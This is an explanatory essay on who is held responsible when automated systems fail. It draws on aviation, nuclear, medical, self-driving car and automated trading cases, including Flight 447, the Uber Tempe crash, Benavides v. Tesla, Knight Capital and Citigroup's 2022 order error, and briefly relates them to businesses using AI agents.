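Elish thinks automation itself sets operators up for blame. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have found that when a machine does most of the work, the people watching it lose practice and their attention drifts. Flight 447's two copilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where they spent more time monitoring systems than handling the aircraft.

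The machine hands over control when it meets conditions it can't manage. These are usually difficult for a person too, and the person has to take over without having followed the problem as it developed. Engineers call this the handoff or handover problem. When the autopilot disconnected on Air France Flight 447, the copilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, with unreliable speed readings and alarms sounding.

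Certification also shifts blame onto pilots. As Elish describes the US guidance, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. Regulators certify the autopilot as equipment, although in practice it works only with a pilot, and no certificate covers how the two interact. So if the autopilot hands over control on time and the pilot then crashes, the autopilot counts as having worked and only the pilot can have failed. The guidance Elish cites is for smaller aircraft than an A330, so it illustrates the reasoning better than it explains this particular crash.

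In US law, too, a decades-old federal regulation makes the pilot in command of an aircraft "directly responsible for" its operation and gives that pilot "final authority" over it. Courts have consistently upheld the regulation. The rule makes sense because somebody on board has to be able to decide. Elish also accepts that people must answer for machines, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. But she objects that control has spread to software and the people who write it, while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. The captain of Flight 447 was out of the cockpit when the trouble began. The American rule did not govern a French airliner, but under a similar rule he would presumably still have been responsible.

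The makers of automation have not always described pilots as the final authority. In 1986 a newspaper quoted an aviation expert praising the Airbus A320, an earlier fly-by-wire model, as smart enough to protect its passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Elish sees a contradiction in treating machines as safer than people until something goes wrong, and then the reverse.

Her mechanism fits Flight 447 much better than Three Mile Island. The plant's emergency pumps had started automatically and were running correctly when the operators overrode them, so the automation had not handed control over to them. The operators also had not lost a skill through lack of practice, because nobody had taught them to deal with this kind of accident. In both cases, though, people had to decide quickly using displays that did not show what they most needed to know.

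Crews also sometimes recover after a handover. Air France crews had met blocked probes several times in 2008 and 2009, and they landed safely and reported the problem. Their experience suggests that the copilots of Flight 447 had some chance of recovering. It also shows that the airline had ample warning, as Babcock & Wilcox had from its engineer.

### When blame reaches the manufacturer

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, whose technicians did not become the moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed a certain incorrect series of commands very quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error as though it had not, so the technician would repeat the dose. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and a 1986 headline in *The New York Times* attributed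 a death to a "Computer Mistake".

One of several differences Elish identifies between the cases is timing. The harm from the Therac-25 came to light slowly, and by the time the press reported it, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Three Mile Island and Flight 447 were sudden, very public events, and people wanted to know who was to blame before anyone had established what had happened.

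The cases also differ in what the operators could see. A technician could learn of an overdose only from a patient who complained of pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong, so it was easier to think they should have fixed it, even though they lacked the information to do so. The pilots had more information, which made them even easier to blame.

The last difference is whether the machine clearly malfunctioned. The Therac-25 did not work as its makers had designed it to, while the A330's computers did. At Three Mile Island a valve jammed, but Elish locates the deeper failure in how people had designed and maintained the plant. A software bug is easier to explain in a headline than a design that works as intended but still leads people into error.

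An AI agent's owner is hard to judge by these standards. The retailer's employee, asleep while the agent edited supplier records, knew as little as a Therac-25 technician did. But nothing in the agent broke, and there may be no bug to find when an agent makes a poor choice that it had permission to make. A company could say that she should have checked the agent's work.

People can be slow to respond even to an obvious defect. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses the Therac-25 as an example of poor risk perception, in which overconfidence in the design led people to ignore or discount reports of harm.

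### How far the evidence goes

Elish chose her accidents because she thought they showed moral crumple zones, so they cannot show how common such zones are. Her evidence about the press is a handful of mostly American stories. She also does not measure how much control each operator had, so we cannot tell from her work how far the blame exceeded that control.

Her study is also about public perceptions of blame, and she says legal liability is beyond its scope. The distinction matters for Flight 447, because the press blamed the pilots and a court eventually convicted the companies. The pilots died in the crash, so no court could have tried them. When the operator survives, a prosecutor can charge a person as well as a company, as was possible after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

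The operators did make serious mistakes. The commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned a small incident at Three Mile Island into a serious accident. Elish doesn't deny this, but she questions how much of the blame operators deserve. She also says she is not against automation, which has made flying much safer overall. An airline might reasonably keep an autopilot that prevents many crashes but occasionally leaves a pilot in an impossible position, though it would still be unfair to blame the pilot.

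Parts of this problem were known long before Elish named it. In 1974 the air safety expert Jerome Lederer argued that the label "pilot error" does not explain why an accident happened, and he wanted investigators to record whether the aircraft's design had induced the mistake. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on civilian harm caused by military teams of people and AI, traces the idea to safety research from the 1980s. It adds that operators can suffer lasting moral injury from being blamed for a failure they could not have caused alone. Its example is the attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, after which the military punished personnel but nobody higher up took responsibility for the systems those personnel had used.

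Nobody seems to have tested Elish's concept by comparing what operators could have done with how much blame they received across a representative set of accidents. However, in experiments reported in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) found that people blame drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

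Kroll and colleagues draw on a wider range of disasters, including Chernobyl, but to illustrate how organisations mishandle risk rather than to test Elish's concept. Another of their examples is the 737 MAX 8. Boeing defended a new subsystem on the plane to regulators by pointing to its record on a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. Kroll and colleagues see a similar habit in AI companies that rely on users to monitor a system after its release, and they call this "laundering responsibility" for safety. Even a user who watches an agent closely may not know what its developer left out of the instructions.

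## Who answered for crashes of partly and fully automated cars

Drivers of automated cars often survive a crash, unlike the pilots of Flight 447, so prosecutors and juries have had to decide how much to blame the driver and how much to blame the company that built the system.

Most of the automation in cars on sale today is driver assistance, which steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 2, and it leaves the driver fully responsible for driving, according to *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are both Level 2 systems, despite their names. A self-driving car, such as one of Waymo's robotaxis, needs nobody to watch it, at least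 on the roads and in the weather it was designed for. Companies that are still developing a self-driving car usually pay someone to sit in it and watch.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data.

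The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. It predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. So it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, which were either standing still or moving along the next lane. Uber also had not programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although it trained its human operators to expect them.

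The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed the software to wait one second before braking in an emergency like this. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but she got no alert when it began. When it ended, the car could no longer stop in time within the braking limit that Uber had set. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard merely to soften a crash, so it sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

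Volvo had built the car with its own automatic braking. Uber switched this off during tests, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

That left Vasquez as the main safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, including about five of the last six seconds. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no activity. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

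Unlike Flight 447's copilots, who were trying to understand what was happening and could not, Vasquez had a clear view and enough time to react, and Uber had forbidden phone use. It seems fair to give her a substantial share of the blame.

But Uber had made this sort of lapse likely. The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", a drift of attention that also affects pilots. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera recorded her face, but Uber seldom checked such footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever looked at hers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers had caught 18 operators using their phones and had fired nine of them. None of the division's more than 1,000 staff worked solely on the safety of testing on public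 roads.

NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. NTSB determines causes but does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

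The prosecutors divided the blame very differently. The Maricopa County Attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), concluded in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case to Maricopa. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

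Polk gave no reasons for clearing Uber, so any explanation of why the driver was convicted and the company was never charged is partly guesswork. The case against Vasquez was simple, since she had one duty and the prosecutors had her phone records and a video of her face. The case against Uber would have rested on a series of decisions, such as delaying the brakes and removing the second operator, which different people had presumably made and could each defend on technical or practical grounds. This is the problem of many hands again, and it is especially hard to overcome in a criminal trial. The timing can't have helped the case against Uber either, since Polk wrote her letter in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about the company's safety culture. And because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury ever considered how far Uber's choices should have counted in her favour.

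Uber did face some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing program in Arizona (Meyer, 2019). When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car, monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's automatic braking on. It also reprogrammed the software to expect jaywalkers and to brake even when a crash was unavoidable. These changes made another death less likely, and Vasquez could not have made any of them. Her conviction may have persuaded other safety drivers to put their phones away, but by then Uber had already dealt with most of what went wrong.

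### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him. Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and also sued Tesla.

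In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. The jury put the total harm at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total Tesla owed to about $243 million.

The plaintiffs accepted that McGee had behaved badly, but they argued that Tesla had sold a system that encouraged drivers to stop paying attention, under a name that exaggerated what it could do, and had not done enough to protect other people from the result. They said the car should have had geofencing to stop McGee from using Autopilot on a road it was not designed for, a camera to check that he was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's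 *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists these three features and disputes the plaintiffs' claims about them. The plaintiffs also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

Tesla argued that McGee deserved all the blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's own control of its speed. The Chamber, a business federation that supports Tesla in the appeal, adds that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It says that the three features were not standard then, and that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake needlessly and cause a collision behind it. It also objects that the plaintiffs' argument gives carmakers a reason to leave out driver assistance. The plaintiffs claimed only that a car with Autopilot needed these features, so Tesla might have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered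 no driver assistance at all.

That last point has some merit, because driver assistance may prevent more crashes than it causes. But the complaint about hindsight is weak for geofencing. After investigating an earlier fatal Autopilot crash near Williston, Florida, NTSB recommended in 2017, two years before the Key Largo crash, that carmakers stop drivers from using partial automation in conditions it was not designed for, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. NTSB also considers the usual way of checking that drivers are engaged, monitoring how they handle the steering wheel, to be inadequate.

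McGee's use of the accelerator is harder for the plaintiffs to explain away, since a driver pressing the pedal is plainly doing some of the driving. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, McGee believed Autopilot would still prevent a crash. If so, he misunderstood what the system would do once he overrode it. The Chamber replies that Tesla's warnings covered exactly this situation. The jury had to decide whether a warning was enough when Tesla could have foreseen that some drivers would misunderstand or ignore it. It assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility.

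Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the parties and their supporters were still filing written arguments in July 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have joined in on Tesla's side.

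Even if Tesla loses on liability, it may end up paying less. Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, but the two sides disagree about which compensatory damages count. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which puts the $200 million award well within the cap. The Chamber would use only Tesla's share, which would lower the cap to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. It argues that otherwise a company that was 1% responsible for $1 million of harm could owe $3 million in punitive damages, 300 times its share of the loss.

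Whatever happens on appeal, the Miami jury could find McGee mostly to blame and still hold Tesla partly responsible. The prosecutors in Arizona couldn't divide blame this way, because a criminal court either convicts a defendant or doesn't. It can't find a safety driver 67% guilty and add the company to the verdict for the rest.

But this way of dividing blame is much better for bystanders than for drivers. According to the Marquette article, most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. In most US states, a driver whom a jury found 67% responsible for his own injuries would receive nothing, even if the jury also found the car defective.

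### The fight over the crash data

A jury can divide responsibility sensibly only if it knows what the car did. Much of that information is stored on computers that the carmaker designed, in formats few outsiders can read.

Tesla told the Benavides plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, according to Electrek, but an independent researcher recovered it. In October 2025, two months after the verdict, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Electrek is openly hostile to Tesla's conduct in the case, and its short account leaves out Tesla's explanation. The Marquette article is more cautious and mentions only suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data its cars would normally keep. It raises them in discussing the punitive damages, along with Tesla's history of crashes and its habit of overstating what Autopilot can do.

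If Electrek's account is right, the plaintiffs could get a full explanation only because someone outside the company had the skill to extract it. Most people who sue over a crash probably won't find such a person. The NTSB notes that nothing requires carmakers to record how an automated driving system was operating, so in some crashes there may be no data to recover.

### The driver who blamed the car

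On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver, who had been delivering food, was charged with manslaughter. He told paramedics that the car was on "Autopilot", and told police that he had been using Full Self-Driving and had "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026).

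The police affidavit, detailed in KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy area home* (2026), gives a different account. The car had slowed almost to a stop when the driver overrode it by pressing the accelerator. As the car approached a turn with its indicator already on, he pressed harder until the pedal was all the way down. He did not brake in the final minute. Investigators found no mechanical fault and no floor mat caught on the pedal. They did find searches on his phone from the previous weeks, including "Tesla FSD too timid", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026).

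The NTSB agreed in its preliminary report of 15 July that Full Self-Driving was engaged and that the driver overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The report does not yet name a probable cause.

Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* reports that the offence carries two to 20 years in prison in Texas. In mid-July he was still in jail, with bond set at $150,000 and a hearing due on 10 August, according to Covering Katy News' *NTSB confirms Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving*. He has not been convicted. Avila's family is suing both him and Tesla.

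The data strongly suggest that the car did not speed up on its own, but they do not show why the driver pressed the pedal. Medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and he seemed alert on video shortly before the crash, but a man who had blacked out could also have kept his foot down. That possibility matters because he is charged with acting recklessly, and someone who is unconscious isn't taking a risk at that moment. A log of what a machine and its user did can therefore show who was in control, but not necessarily who deserves blame.

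McGee also overrode his car with the accelerator, and the jury still held Tesla partly responsible. The difference may lie in what each driver expected. McGee seems to have trusted the system too much, which Tesla's marketing could have encouraged. The searches in Katy suggest that the driver found the system too cautious and wanted to go faster. If the prosecutors are right about him, he deserves most of the blame, and calling him a moral crumple zone would be a mistake. That would still leave the design question of whether a car that detects it is on a 30 mph street should let anyone floor the accelerator towards a house.

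Within four days of the crash in Katy, Tesla published its version of the data, which cleared the company, but the plaintiffs in the Benavides case were still fighting over data years later. The cases also differed in other ways, including that police investigating the Katy crash extracted the data directly from the car.

### Cars with nobody at the wheel

The cases so far all involve a person whose job was to watch. A self-driving car has no such person, so someone else must be legally responsible for it.

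Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised self-driving car must have a company that answers for how it drives. This "authorised self-driving entity" is usually the car's manufacturer or the developer of its software. To count as self-driving, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene at once. The company must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. Regulators can fine it, order it to fix a problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information is a crime, and a more serious one if somebody is killed or badly hurt as a result.

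Some authorised cars will still have a person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person is immune from prosecution for how it drives, such as for speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for other things, such as insuring the car. If the car asks them to take over, they become answerable for the driving again after a set period. The Act therefore keeps a version of the handover problem, although it gives the person a warning and time to respond, whereas Vasquez's alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

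The Act leaves drivers of cars like McGee's fully responsible, but it restricts marketing that could lead people to think an assistance system can drive itself. This restriction addresses something close to the plaintiffs' complaint about the name "Autopilot", and a regulator can enforce it before anyone is hurt. The Act is still largely untested. In 2025 the government planned to bring all of it into force in the second half of 2027.

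On 11 November 2026, California disciplined Waymo by barring its driverless cars from freeways, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

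In this case, nobody spent years establishing who had been in control. The car had no driver to accuse of looking at a phone, and Waymo could not say that a user had ignored its warnings. The restriction also came before a death. This case did far better than Tempe on influence and consequence because the penalty fell directly on the company that could change the software to prevent a repeat.

Removing the human supervisor is acceptable only when the machine is safe enough without one. Uber's software in 2018 was nowhere near good enough to run without Vasquez, who would probably have saved Herzberg if she had been looking. Waymo's cars are much better. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. When a machine is safe enough on its own, a supervisor who adds little safety may mainly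 give the company someone to blame.

Clear responsibility also depends on a regulator that is willing to act and has a permission it can withdraw. Waymo needs California's permission to operate, and the state could bar it from freeways but leave it the city streets, where the service continued. A company that uses AI agents in its accounts department usually needs no such permission. If it removes the employee who nominally approves each payment, it can no longer blame her, but outsiders may find it just as hard to learn what happened or to make the company change.

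Even when one company is in charge, many people inside it share responsibility. Under the UK Act, a victim can tell which company to approach. The Act can't by itself identify which engineer or manager decided to accept a risk, but for most purposes that may not matter, as long as the company has to pay for the decision and correct it.

### The crashes that never reach a jury

These cases are unusual among crashes involving automation. According to Reuters, the US road safety regulator has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which it believed driver assistance was involved. Those crashes reportedly killed about two dozen people, and only a handful have led to a verdict.

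Settlements explain some of the gap. In September 2026 Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck in California at 70 mph (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). The family said Tesla and Elon Musk had led him to trust Autopilot too much, while Tesla said he had ignored its warnings. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and allowed the case to go to a jury trial, at which Musk's statements would have come under scrutiny. The terms are confidential. The family may have received a large sum, but Tesla did not have to explain its conduct in public.

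Companies have a reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so verdicts may make them look less culpable than they are. Juries in California state courts found for Tesla in two Autopilot cases in 2023, before it lost Benavides in Miami. But lawyers are more willing to take cases that, like Benavides, have a sympathetic victim and a rich defendant, which can make companies look more culpable than they are. Prosecutors tend to choose cases in which the evidence against one person is easy to explain, such as a streaming record or a pedal pressed to the floor.

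Tesla also gets attention for reasons that have little to do with how its cars compare with others. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they must still watch the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which a Ford using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. These crashes have had far less publicity than Tesla's.

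Averted crashes are the largest group of events missing from the court record. When a driver looks up in time and brakes, nobody sues, and often nobody records what happened. These cases therefore show who answered for some failures of human supervision, but not how often supervision works.

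## What automated trading shows about accountability at machine speed

Programs that trade shares send orders too fast for anyone to review them. By 2010 such programs could send more than 1,000 orders a second, according to *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. The SEC calculated that if a program malfunctioned and kept repeating an order for 300 shares at $20 each, it could send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in the two minutes staff might take to notice.

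Years before anyone deployed an AI agent, brokers and regulators had to work out how a firm can answer for software that acts too fast for its staff to follow.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it made unintended trades for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC explained the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

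Knight sent orders to the stock exchanges through a program called SMARS. It split each "parent" order, such as a customer's request to buy some shares, into smaller "child" orders and sent them wherever the shares were available. SMARS also contained an old function called Power Peg. While Knight used it, a counter added up the shares that the child orders had traded, so that Power Peg stopped once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS, which left Power Peg with no way to stop, and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

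In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a scheme for small investors' orders, which the New York Stock Exchange was starting on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copying the new code to the eight SMARS servers missed one. Knight did not ask a second technician to check the work, and had no written procedure that required it.

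Knight had a chance to catch the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of its systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them in time.

The seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which sent out child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that information. In 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and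 had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, in an account with a limit of $2 million. But Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Several kinds of trade ended up in the same account, and staff could not quickly tell where the trades behind this position were coming from.

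Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The operators at Three Mile Island had made a similar mistake when they shut down emergency pumps that were working correctly, because they too could not see what was wrong.

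So Knight's staff had the authority to intervene and knew within minutes that they should, but they made the problem worse. They could have done much more earlier. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the new code could have prevented the episode. It also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. That comparison matters because each child order was probably unremarkable by itself. The error was in the number of orders, and software can count orders far faster than a person can read them.

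### Control to match the liability

Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire a consultant to review its controls, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC charged no one else in the case, and its order refers to the person who missed the eighth server only as "one of Knight's technicians".

In Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors convicted the safety driver, Vasquez, and never charged Uber. The outcomes differed partly because Vasquez broke a rule, whereas the technician at Knight made a slip, and nobody died at Knight. The SEC also had a legal reason to pursue the firm, because the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) places its duties on brokers. This was the first case under that rule.

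The SEC had proposed the rule in January 2010, well before Knight's failure, to deal with a gap between what brokers were liable for and what they controlled. Every broker has an identifier for trading on an exchange. Some brokers let fast-trading customers use that identifier to send orders straight to the exchange, without passing through the broker's own systems or any checks, which the industry called "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for every trade made under its identifier, but the SEC pointed out that it could be unaware of the trades and unable to stop them.

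The SEC made brokers take more control rather than making them liable for less. Its rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker to have preset limits that reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital threshold, if its price or size is out of bounds, or if it looks like a duplicate. The financial limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may pass certain other checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but only by written contract, and the original broker keeps overall responsibility.

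In the supplier case, the retailer made an employee answer for an agent whose permissions she could not change. Under a rule like the SEC's, whoever answered for the agent would also have to control its limits.

Rule 15c3-5 also requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls comply and that the firm has reviewed them. This did not work at Knight, though it seems like a good way to make a powerful person take an interest. In 2011, Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls mostly by listing them and confirming that they functioned as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October, another Knight system traded on test data left over from a weekend drill, and the firm lost almost $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

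Then in March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC found that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements in a report with much the same error, and all of them believed the firm was complying.

Correcting the certificate's wording would not have helped much, because the controls were inadequate. A signature makes it easy to identify someone who should have known, but the person signing may know no more than the people reporting to them. The SEC treated the defective certificate as a violation by Knight and took no action against the chief executive in this case. Certification may still do some good if it makes executives ask harder questions, but Knight's experience suggests it can also become a formality.

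The fine was small next to the $460 million that Knight had already lost. The loss was probably the more effective deterrent, and it fell on a firm that could have prevented the failure. Brokers have an unusually strong reason to want good limits on their trading programs, since they can lose their own money when one malfunctions. But a company whose agent sends a supplier's payment to the wrong account may be able to leave the supplier to deal with the consequences, at least for a while.

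### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A system can also pause to ask a person for approval. Citigroup had such a system on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, when a trader at its London-based business meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the one for dollar value. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the resulting order was to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms behave.

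The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down and the program had substituted minus 1 for the price of the index. As a result, the field the trader looked at showed minus 58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

Next a box appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which a trader could not override, but most came from soft blocks, which a trader could. The most important warning came from a soft block that compared the whole order with a limit of $100 million. Because of the missing data, it showed only a message that the system could not find the order's value, and it was at the bottom of the list. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. A final box showed the total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

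The trader's last click is hard to excuse, but the $196 billion figure came after hundreds of warnings that the system let traders dismiss together. A person who regularly clicks through such boxes may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The FCA found that the box was badly designed and that Citigroup had failed to review whether it worked.

The automatic controls did much better. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order before it left the trader's system. Missing data and closed markets stopped another $7 billion. An algorithm divided the remaining $189 billion into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, which limited how much could be sold in the first few minutes. As it began selling, other controls suspended $163 billion of orders. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes and lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell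 just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

Citigroup had also assigned people to watch for mistakes like this, but they did not catch this one in time, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of large firms. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk. That desk received 284 alerts, each for an order of more than $25 million, and passed none on. Its staff were phoning round the bank and reading newswires to find out why the market had dropped, without realising that their own firm was selling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the desk 20 minutes after the trade was over, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

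In the end the trader caught the error. While checking whether a junior colleague had recorded a client's trade correctly, the trader looked at a different screen, which showed how much the desk stood to gain or lose if the market moved. It showed that the desk had sold $800 million more than it held, when it should have shown a holding worth about $1 billion. That shortfall was rising quickly. The trader went back to the order and cancelled it after several attempts.

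A person did stop the sale, because a screen showed a single total that was plainly wrong and the trader knew roughly what it should be. The alerts had not worked. The people assigned to monitor the system had hundreds of separate alerts about a trade they knew nothing about.

A hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, but the London desk did not get one until 11 days after the error. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

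The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failings worse because it and Citigroup's own risk and compliance staff had repeatedly raised concerns about the bank's trading controls since 2018. A preset limit is less useful if the people it constrains can change it at will. The regulator found that between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders changed a control on the maximum value of trades 985 times without the approval the bank's policy required.

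The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000. The fines totalled about £61.6 million after a 30% discount for settling, according to the Bank of England. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers that advised the PRA, reported that this was the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Both notices penalise the firm and identify the person who made the mistake only as "the trader".

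Unlike Knight's fine, these fines exceeded the firm's loss on the trade, and they fell on the organisation that had set the limits. Citigroup had already fixed the most relevant controls within two weeks of the incident. The change was easy to make once somebody decided it mattered, so it is harder to explain why London went without the New York limit for nine years.

### When nobody could say what had happened

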